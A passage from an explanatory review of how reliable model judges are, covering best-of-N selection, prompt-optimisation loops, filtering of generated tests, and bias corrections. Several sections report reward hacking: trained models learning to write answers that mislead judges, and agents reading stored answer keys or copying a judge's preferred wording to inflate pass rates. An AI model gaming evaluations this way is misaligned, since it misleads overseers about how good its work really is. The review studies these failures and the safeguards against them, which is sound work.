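| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The judge that was best at the start held up best, but its error rate on wrong answers still nearly tripled. Three of the others started within about two points of each other and finished up to 13 points apart, so a test on ordinary answers only roughly predicts how well a judge will withstand training.

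This small model's accuracy stayed at about 32% when it was rewarded for correct answers instead of a judge's approval. Training on the judges' verdicts therefore explains the falls in the table, but not the lack of improvement. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 points from the correct-answer reward, and no judge's reward produced a comparable gain.

Stronger judges can also be misled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B against judges that reason before scoring. The model learned to write responses that mislead judges. It outranked far more capable models on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A leaderboard that uses a model judge can therefore reward this kind of training even if that judge was not used in the training.

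### Picking the best of several answers

Selection can inflate a score without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question and the judge picks one. Before training, the judge from the first example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model gets a hard question right in 5% of its attempts, then 4.5% of attempts are correct and accepted (0.05 × 0.90) and 28.5% are wrong and accepted (0.95 × 0.30), so the judge accepts 33% of attempts in total. It will almost certainly accept at least one of 16 independent attempts, but an accepted answer has only a 14% chance of being correct (4.5 / 33).

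More attempts can't raise that 14%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how a judge that accepts wrong answers limits the success rate however many attempts are made, whereas one that rejects correct answers only makes the search longer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, with N attempts, wrongly accepted answers lower the success rate by at most N times the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If that share is 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points with five attempts, but with 100 attempts the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

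Zhou found the same pattern in code. Qwen 3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged its own programs, while hidden tests showed which ones worked. Without selection, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true rate. When the judge picked one program out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Using a larger judge, Qwen 3 8B, reduced the 59-point gap to 38 points.

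A judge can also do well in an ordinary validation and still be poor at choosing the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user requests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

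Much of the correlation came from differences between requests. If all four answers to one request are good and all four to another are poor, a judge can score both groups correctly without knowing which answer is best in either. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. Asking it to compare answers directly broke most of the ties. When it chose between two answers, direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement that its choices achieved from 21% to 61%, although the test included some deliberately easy pairs.

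### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the maths problems, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it missed wrong answers. When told to work out the solution before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing and could accept only a match. In the MT-Bench study, solving the problems separately had similarly helped GPT-4 as a judge.

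A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it can't do this more often than it gets problems wrong itself. Zhou also used such a judge as the training reward, this time hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

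The judge's own solution serves as the answer key, so the method depends on how well the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, committing to its own solution first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but raised the 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also offers less protection when the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes. It needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it would not help with a travel blog post.

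### Judges in prompt-optimisation loops

Companies also use judges to improve prompts. One model rewrites an agent's instructions, the agent takes a test, and the system keeps the new version if the score rises. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality, and sorts eleven failures into four classes:

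- **Judge bias.** The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error. It described the error handling approvingly as defensive.
- **Failures in the test software or metric.** A rewrite deleted a judge's entire rubric, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The software filled in a 3 for every score, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the system promoted the broken prompt.
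- **Errors in the ground truth.** A data bug labelled some contracts that broke the rules as compliant. The optimiser removed correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match those labels.
- **Reward hacking.** Agents found stored answer keys and scored 100% on a test where their real score was 68.1%. In another case, an optimiser matched the wording that a judge preferred, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% although the agent was no better at finding defects.

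Wahi proposes using fixed rules to decide whether to keep an edit to a prompt, with the judge only advising. A program first checks that the edit is small, leaves the prompt readable and doesn't tell the agent to open files. A judge model then reviews the wording, but it can't overrule a rejection by the program. Finally, the system repeats the test and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls. Some tests also include a case that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

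In about 50 rounds of optimisation, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six were edits that the reviewing judge had approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The last check is only as reliable as the pass rate, though, and a judge decides what passes on some of Wahi's tests. An edit that exploits that judge would raise the pass rate and be kept. Wahi acknowledges that three of the eleven failures have no mechanical remedy.

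This is one practitioner's catalogue, based on a single family of models and tests of 9 to 100 cases, mostly run once. It shows that these failures happen but not how common they are. Wahi also does not compare the system with a loop without the safeguards.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports a more controlled test. A model converted pictures of tables into web code and revised the code for each table seven times using a judge's comments, while a program measured how closely each version matched the correct table. On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772. Some revisions were better than the original, but no rule for choosing versions by the judge's score beat keeping the first version on both of Kim's sets of tables. The decline was just as large without the judge's comments, so the repeated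 rewriting caused it, and the judge failed to detect it.

### Keeping only the data a judge likes

Developers often create training data by generating many answers and discarding those that a judge rejects, which is also a form of selection. In the first example, this filter would keep 54 answers, a third of them wrong. If the generator had already learned to produce answers the judge accepts, the filter would keep 72, half of them wrong, and the larger data set would look like an improvement.

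The wrong answers are also concentrated on the hardest questions, where a generator needs many attempts before one passes. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-mark maths solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that needed two attempts and 49% of those to problems that needed five to eight. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 6.7% and 12.6% of the same groups, so using it as a second judge would have missed most of the errors.

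A filter also shapes the data through the correct answers it discards. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", with judges supplying the reward. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Empire, on twelve of the training questions, and one strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known when asked new questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still knew most of them.

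A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt. The loss did not show up in the models' overall accuracy or refusal rates. Wrong answers that a judge had rewarded, by contrast, mostly did not spread beyond the question on which the model had learned them. In Zhou's experiment the errors did carry over to new problems, probably because a model can make the working in a maths solution look convincing on any problem, while a short factual answer contains little besides the fact.

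Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before using the judge in training. The same count would be useful for a generated test, because a judge that rejects correct answers in one subject could remove most of that subject's questions.

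## Filtering generated questions and answer keys

Filtering tries to remove the faulty items from a generated test before any model takes it. Take a test of 1,000 questions, 150 of which have the wrong answer key. A checker examines every item and keeps 90% of those with a correct key and 30% of those with a wrong one. On average, the results are:

| | Correct keys | Wrong keys | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
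| Before filtering | 850 | 150 | 15% |
| After one checker | 765 | 45 | 5.6% |
| After a second, independent checker | 688.5 | 13.5 | 1.9% |
| After a second checker that makes the same mistakes | 765 | 45 | 5.6% |

One pass leaves 810 items, and a second, independent pass leaves about 702. A second checker that makes the same mistakes keeps the same 810, so it adds expense without removing any more items. Real pairs of models share many of their errors, so they fall between these two cases.

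### Programs and proof checkers

When an item includes runnable code, a program can remove the item if the code crashes, fails its tests or gives the wrong output. This check can still miss faults in the task itself. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a set of generated programming tasks with reference solutions and automatic tests. In a human audit of 150 of these tasks, 10% were poorly defined and 12.7% had a wrong reference solution. The expected test outputs were wrong just as often.

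Nearly all of the wrong outputs (94%) came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying how to read the input or print the result, and whose tests expected an empty output. A simple rule can reject every such task without using a model, and by this count about one label in 130 would still be wrong. Somebody had to read the tasks to discover that the rule was needed.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. To build a test, people or models translate each problem into a formal statement for the tested model to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) stresses that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the original problem.

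Small errors in translating a problem into formal language can change the problem. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. *CAM-Bench* (2026) warns that a statement can compile even though it omits an assumption, weakens the conclusion or replaces the exercise with an easier theorem. A model that proves the easier version still gets full credit. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such simplifications in a set of formalised problems, including goals stated only for non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers.

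These mistakes are common even when people do the translating. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. People translated and reviewed all 50, but audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven other theorems, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers checked these findings by hand. The kernel could not detect these errors.

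### Comparison with a source document

If a generator works from a document, a checker can compare each claim with that document and remove items that contain unsupported claims. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test for judge models. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, and the generator plants one flaw in a single turn of one of them. The judge has to name the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the items.

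| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the conversations was inconsistent | 6 | 1,194 |
| Conversations departed from the plan | 163 | 1,031 |
| Document did not support a claim | 210 | 821 |
| All judges gave the same verdict | 118 | 703 |
| People found a fault | 17 | 686 |
| Among the hardest 5% | 34 | 652 |

Comparison with the document removed the most items, but many faults remained. The researchers read a random 120 of the 703 pairs left after the automatic checks and found that 17 (14%) were mislabelled or ambiguous, though they call the rate of mislabelling low. At that rate, the 583 unread pairs would contain about 83 more faulty ones, but the final cut removed only 34 pairs in total. Checking against the document can confirm that a claim has support, but not that an item has only one defensible answer.

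### Answering the question again

A checker can also answer the question without seeing the key, since it might adopt the key's answer if it saw it. A program can then remove the item if the checker's answer differs from the key. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used three models to supply the right label for each item instead of assessing the existing one.

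In the 1,000-item example, this kind of filter keeps 90% of the sound items because the checker answers 90% of them correctly. It keeps 30% of the faulty ones because the checker gives the same wrong answer as the key for 30% of them. The 30% rate would result if the checker got half of those questions wrong and, when wrong, matched the key 60% of the time, which is how often pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard chose the same wrong option.

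The mistakes that pass the filter are therefore mostly ones that the generator and the checker share. This usually makes a different model a better checker than the generator itself, but the benefit is small if the generator still makes the final decision, as it does in *Silencer*'s label calibration.

### Majority agreement among models

A panel of models can vote on each label, and the vote can be compared with the answer key. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured label error before and after this kind of filtering. Its test contains 12,726 generated product listings, each paired with a claim about the product. The label records whether the listing supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. If a listing describes a laptop stand with a "silver finish", the claim that the stand is silver is labelled correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and the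 claim that it weighs 1.2 kg is unknown.

Seven models each voted on every item with three different prompts, for a total of 21 votes per item. When the majority matched the generator's label, the researchers accepted the item. Otherwise, an expert decided. The expert reviewed 1,416 items and found the original label wrong on 946.

Scarinci and colleagues also had an expert audit 400 of the accepted items. The expert overturned none of the 100 items with unanimous votes and 12 of the 300 with split votes. The researchers estimate from these figures that filtering reduced the share of wrong labels from 9.5% to 2.1%.

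Most of that improvement depended on the expert. Simply replacing each disputed label with the majority's choice would have corrected 786 errors but introduced 470. About 7% of the labels would still have been wrong, including the undetected errors among the accepted items.

The 21 votes were also worth far fewer than 21 independent ones. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is:

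effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so together they counted as about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as fewer than three. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. A panel of three models with one prompt each was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

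In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, disagreement between most models and the answer key was a poor sign that the key was wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged 1,140 questions with such disagreement. An automatic verifier with web search checked 998 of them, confirming a wrong label in 23.8% and classing 65.4% as false alarms. At those rates, deleting every flagged question would have removed almost three correctly labelled questions for each mislabelled one.

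This may be because the product claims can be checked against a short text, while many cybersecurity questions require specialist facts that most of the models may not know. The original error rate also matters, because the fewer errors a test has, the more sound items a filter removes for each error it catches. In the 1,000-item example, 105 of the 190 removed items, or 55%, have wrong keys. If only 30 keys had been wrong to begin with, the same checker would have removed 21 of them along with 97 sound items, so only 18% of the removed items would have had wrong keys.

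### A judge's quality score

In the last kind of automatic filter, a judge decides whether an item is good enough or rates its quality. *RARE* (2026), a test of document search, used a judge to screen first the information and then the questions built on it. Eight researchers reviewed 480 items, half of which the judge had passed. They agreed with the judge on 57.5% of the items it rejected at the first stage and 50.8% at the second, so they found nearly half of its rejections unnecessary.

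In *RARE*, 20 of the 240 items that the judge passed were faulty, or 8.3%. *RARE* reports this as 4.2% because it divides by all 480 items, including the 240 that the judge rejected and that would never appear in the test. In another validation, *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two people each accepted at least 88% of the items that a model had accepted, so the error rate could be as high as 12%.

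In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had GPT-5 nano write 10,000 course reviews. A program first chose one to three topics for each review, such as workload or exam fairness, and a sentiment for each topic. These choices became the labels, so a label was wrong whenever the generator failed to express it in the text.

A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each review and gave it an audit score, the share of its labels whose sentiment the text supported. A review with two of its three labels supported scored 0.67. The average score was 0.58, and 37.5% of the reviews scored 1 while 22.2% scored 0.

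Aperstein and Apartsin compared the audit with human judgement on real student comments that people had already labelled. They made faulty labels by reversing a sentiment or adding a topic the student had not mentioned. The audit kept 69% of the genuine labels and rejected 89% of the reversed ones and 87% of those with an invented topic. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.56. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which comes from a different company than the generator, reached 0.62.

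A filter with these rates would cut the 1,000-item test to about 605 items, 3% of them with wrong keys, and would discard nearly a third of the sound items. Errors that arise naturally are probably harder to catch than reversed labels. Three people read 300 of the generated reviews and found the stated topic in 55% of the quarter with the lowest audit scores and 79% of the quarter with the highest. The score is therefore useful for ranking reviews, but even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a correct label.

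Aperstein and Apartsin also trained a small language model, BERT, on different parts of the collection and tested it on 2,829 real student comments. These are the averages of eight training runs, where a lower error is better:

| Training data | Reviews | Average audit score | Sentiment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring quarter | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.389 |
| Highest-scoring half | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.356 |
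| Random half | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.411 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.351 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.710 |

The highest-scoring half of the collection was better training data than a random half, and the lowest-scoring quarter was very poor. Using only the highest-scoring half took half as much training as using the full collection, but it did not make the model more accurate.

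### Human review of a sample

Reviewing a random sample by hand gives an estimate of how many errors remain, but it removes only the ones in the sample. Tang and colleagues, for instance, could remove 17 faulty pairs only because they had read them. Even finding no errors among 100 unanimous items, as in *SynthAVE*, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Reviewers must also be able to recognise a fault. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) asked an early OpenAI model for stories with the structure of particular games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Crowdworkers accepted 34% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and 74% of those about punishment.

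Passing this review was weak evidence that a prisoner's dilemma story was sound. Crowdworkers and a language model both had trouble judging whether a story had the right structure, and up to 85% of faulty stories passed. In the 1,000-item example, a checker that keeps 85% of the wrong items and 90% of the right ones would reduce the error rate only from 15% to 14.3%.

Reviewers can be more effective if they concentrate on disputed items. The expert in *SynthAVE* did this, and human review of 11% of the test found most of its errors.

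### What filtering costs

Sound items differ in how likely they are to survive filtering. If 170 of the 850 sound items in the example are hard, a checker might keep 97.5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. It would still keep 90% overall, but the hard items would fall from 20% of the sound ones to 13%. A model that answers 95% of the easy items and half of the hard ones correctly would then score 89% on the sound items instead of 86%, only because the test has become easier.

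Wrong labels tend to collect among the hard items, so keeping every hard item isn't a solution. Tang and colleagues rated the difficulty of each pair from the judges' verdicts and found most of the mislabelled and ambiguous pairs near the top of the scale, so they dropped the hardest 5%. Putting those pairs back barely changed the ranking of the 21 judges, but the hardest items matter more on a test that has to separate the best few models.

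One way to limit the loss is to restore some of the disputed items. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, a person checked 500 items on which the models did not agree. The researchers then restored the remaining disputed items from datasets where more than half of the checked labels were correct. This keeps the collection close to its original mix, but nearly half of the restored labels could be wrong.

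Some developers instead remove items that are too easy. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can find errors that a generator has planted in scientific papers, and it excludes every error that an internal check could find. This left 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 7% of those written by GPT-5.

A difficulty filter, which removes questions that a solver answers in agreement with the key, can concentrate wrong keys, since a planted "error" that isn't an error is hard to find. If a solver matches the key on 80% of 850 items with correct keys and 10% of 150 items with wrong keys, removing every match leaves 170 items with correct keys and 135 with wrong ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 15% to 44%, so the remaining keys need a separate check after filtering.

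Filters can also change the balance of subjects. *RankJudge* began with 400 pairs each in machine learning, medicine and finance, and ended with 240, 194 and 218. The check against the source document removed 29% of the medical pairs that reached that stage, but only 11% of the machine learning ones.

The filtering model can also gain an unfair advantage. If the checker in the example keeps only the items on which its answer matches the key, it will score 100% on the finished test. Another model with the same ability but independent mistakes matches the key on only 702 of the 810 items and scores 87%.

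In *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on items it had written and checked. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. The experiment does not show how much of GPT-5.5's advantage came from writing the items and how much from checking them. Either way, the safest course is to leave both models out of the ranking.

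### Cleaner training data and cleaner tests

An early study, *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023), found that cleaner labels did not improve the model trained on them. The study used FLAN-PaLM, a large Google model, to label whether summaries agreed with the news articles they described. Experts checked 100 examples and found that 89% of the labels were correct. Nearly all the errors were summaries that FLAN-PaLM had wrongly labeled consistent, so the researchers asked it whether it was sure about each summary with that label and dropped those for which it changed its answer.

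The filter removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by about 5%. But a smaller model trained on the filtered data had an average AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.864 without the filter. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the high quality of the original labels and the model's tolerance of some noise. The filter may also have removed borderline summaries that were useful for training.

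Training can tolerate wrong labels because a model learns from many examples at once, and scattered errors partly cancel out. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure in which a model answers each question several times, a quality check keeps a good answer if there is one, and an outside source answers the remaining questions. It proves that repeated training leads to an almost perfect model even if only a small, fixed share of the outside answers is right. But the proof assumes that the quality check never makes a mistake, and no model-based filter in this section comes close to that.

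In a test, by contrast, each wrong key takes a mark from a model that answers correctly. In the 1,000-item example, a perfect model would score 85% before filtering, 94.4% after one pass and 98.1% after two independent passes. The effect also appears with a real model, BERT, which Aperstein and Apartsin tested on 1,000 generated course reviews that it had not seen in training. They measured F1, which combines the share of reported topics that were right with the share of labelled topics that the model found. BERT scored 0.276 on all the reviews and 0.307 on those whose labels the audit fully supported. Some of that gain may have come from clearer or simpler reviews rather than from better labels.

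Comparisons between closely matched models need especially accurate answer keys. An estimated 2.1% of labels are still wrong after filtering, so Scarinci and colleagues advise treating a difference of less than about two points between systems as unresolved.

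## Screening individual verdicts

Before counting a verdict towards a score, testers can run the judge again, get verdicts from other judges, change the instructions, adjust for a known bias or set the item aside. Most of these methods require extra model calls, and some discard correct verdicts along with wrong ones.

### Asking in both orders

The usual defence against position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and trust the verdict only if it picks the same answer both times. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each with one better answer. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer in both orders, and it is right on 72 of them. On the other 20 it switches, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Asking only once, in a random order, would give 100 verdicts, about 82% of them correct. Asking twice and dropping the pairs where the judge switches leaves 80 verdicts,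 90% of them correct.

The tester still has to decide how to score the other 20 pairs. Recording them as ties leaves the judge right on only 72 of the 100. The tester can instead average the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so A wins with low confidence.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested averaging with four open-weight judges on three benchmarks, leaving out pairs that people had called ties. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 5 points in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

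### Comparing the remedies

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared nine ways of prompting and combining judges, including a plain prompt. The five judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They judged 400 answer pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better on the surface.

One prompt contained a rubric, which asked the judge to score five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Another asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A combined method used both in one prompt and asked in both orders. Whenever the two orders disagreed, Soumik recorded a tie. These are the average rates of agreement with the human labels across the five judges:

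| Method | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Both orders | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Rubric, reasoning and both orders | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Ties explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but with the plain prompt four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties. Asking in both orders raised those judges' share to between 13% and 21%, which gave them more chances to match the human labels. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie never matches the label. Asking in both orders can only turn a verdict into a tie, so it can't raise agreement on LLMBar, and it lowered it by 1.5 to 11.1 points depending on the judge.

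Claude Sonnet 4 gained for another reason. With the plain prompt, it already called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, yet it agreed with people on only 58.0% of the pairs. The combined method halved its ties and raised its agreement to 69.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement on MT-Bench, 71.0%, and cost about a tenth of a cent per pair. With 400 pairs the margin of error is about 5 points, so its lead over Claude and Llama, both at 69.5%, could be due to chance. No method changed agreement much for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

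Prompting judges to reason before giving a verdict was the safest choice, since it lowered no judge's agreement on either benchmark. But it did not remove their preference for formatted text. Claude's score fell only from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version of the same content. Soumik ran these tests in spring 2025, and newer judges that reason by default may benefit less from such a prompt.

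### Repeated runs and panels

Asking the same judge several times reduces random variation. If a judge returns the right verdict on a pair in 80% of runs, the majority of three runs is right 89.6% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

On a harder pair, where the judge is right in 30% of runs, the same calculation gives 21.6%. Repetition therefore makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is correct.

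The formula also applies to a panel of three different judges. If each is right on 80% of the items and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 89.6%. If all three make their mistakes on the same items, the majority is also right on only 80%, even though each item needs three verdicts instead of one.

Real panels are often closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had been labelled by 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective votes in the previous section, the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones.

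The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

On the main set, the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the panel, and on two other sets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a tester seldom knows in advance which judge will be best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the main set, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. A panel can therefore guard against choosing a poor judge, and it can be small, because the first five judges supplied 90% of the effective votes. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independence.

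Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on those a defensible minority reading counts as an error. This probably exaggerates how often the judges make the same errors, but on pairs from RewardBench, too, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

Shared errors also widen the margin of error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes ten open-weight judges whose ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. If a tester collects ten votes on each of 100 pairs and treats them as 1,000 independent observations, the true margin of error is about 1.7 times the calculated one. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

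### Adjusting for length

Another approach is to estimate how much a judge favours long answers and subtract that amount. The usual model for pairwise verdicts gives each answer a quality θ and each presentation feature a weight:

P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's preference for length, κ is its preference for the first position, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time with position bias removed, which corresponds to a total of 1. The judge would give the same verdicts whether the long answer is better by 1 and the judge ignores length, or the answers are equally good and the judge has a length preference of 1.

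*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) proves that this problem remains for any number of answers. Adding an amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. In the paper's experiments, 26 times as many comparisons provided no further information about c. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear in either position.

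A program can still produce a "corrected" ranking, but only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers for which that was true. They built the answers from true and false statements, padded some with impressive but empty phrases, and had each judge compare 30 of them, of which five were fully correct. For five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o mini, the correction raised the share of fully correct answers ranked in the top five by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the strongest judges had already ranked all five there without it. Taking a majority over both orders did not help, because swapping the answers does not change their lengths.

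The correction made results worse where longer answers really were better. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, it lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, it lowered the share of the best answers found from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 supplied the reference ranking and favors detailed answers, so its bias could explain part of the apparent harm.

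Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original does. In their tests, this check never allowed a harmful correction when it used ten or more comparisons, but even with 40 it allowed only 59% of the helpful ones.

The other solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions are then equal in quality, so the judge's choice between them shows its preference for length. This works only if the tester controls the wording and the extra words add nothing of value.

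### When removing a bias hides real differences

A prompt that tells the judge to ignore a feature can also make it ignore quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, published in September 2026, examines judges' preference for citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with added source labels and displayed evidence 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. The researchers tried five prompts, ranging from an ordinary request to a strict instruction that favoured ties. The stricter prompts removed the preference for citations.

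They then used 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct. The plain answer gave the full chain of evidence, while the other had citations but omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs. With the second-strictest prompt, which put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%, and the rest were ties. With the strictest prompt, both rates fell to between 11% and 15%. GPT-5.5's rate fell to 2%, although it had chosen the better answer almost every time with the ordinary prompt.

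The judges still recognised clearly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy, so a test using only such answers would have missed the damage. A tie is right when two answers have the same content, and reasonable when people can't tell which is better either, but it hides information when people see a clear difference.

The strictest prompt almost requires this result. Even the correctness-first prompt gives a judge some reason to call a tie when both final answers are correct. A prompt therefore needs to state which differences count as well as which to ignore, and a tester should try it on pairs with a known difference in quality.

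A two-step method avoided most of the loss. In the first call, a model turned each answer into a neutral record of its conclusion, evidence and missing steps, without the citations. In the second, the judge compared the records and chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. This cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The first step also did part of the judging, because the record had to note missing support, the flaw the researchers had planted.

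### Judges trained for the task

A developer can also train a model specifically to judge. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, in three stages. The model first learned to apply a written rubric and explain its verdicts. It then saw pairs of verdicts on the same item and learned to prefer the one that did not depend on the order, length or format of the answers. The last stage rewarded it when the scores it gave to individual answers agreed with its choices between pairs of answers.

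On a test with human labels, training raised agreement from 69.6% to 76.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large, reached 72.8%. Leaving out any one stage lowered the result by 1 to 3 points. On a second test, the larger model was still slightly ahead, with 79.6% against 78.8%.

FairJudge can also give a verdict without an explanation, and in this mode it marked 1,000 items in 79 seconds on one consumer graphics card. But its pointwise scores were consistent with its pairwise choices only 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% before training, so a team could still reach different conclusions depending on which format it used.

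The preferred verdicts in the second stage came from a stronger judge model, so FairJudge may have learned some of that model's mistakes. One of the three main tests also came from the same process as FairJudge's training data, though with different items. The human-labelled test is therefore the best evidence that training helped, but it compared FairJudge with other open-weight models, not the strongest commercial judges.

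### Leaving uncertain items undecided

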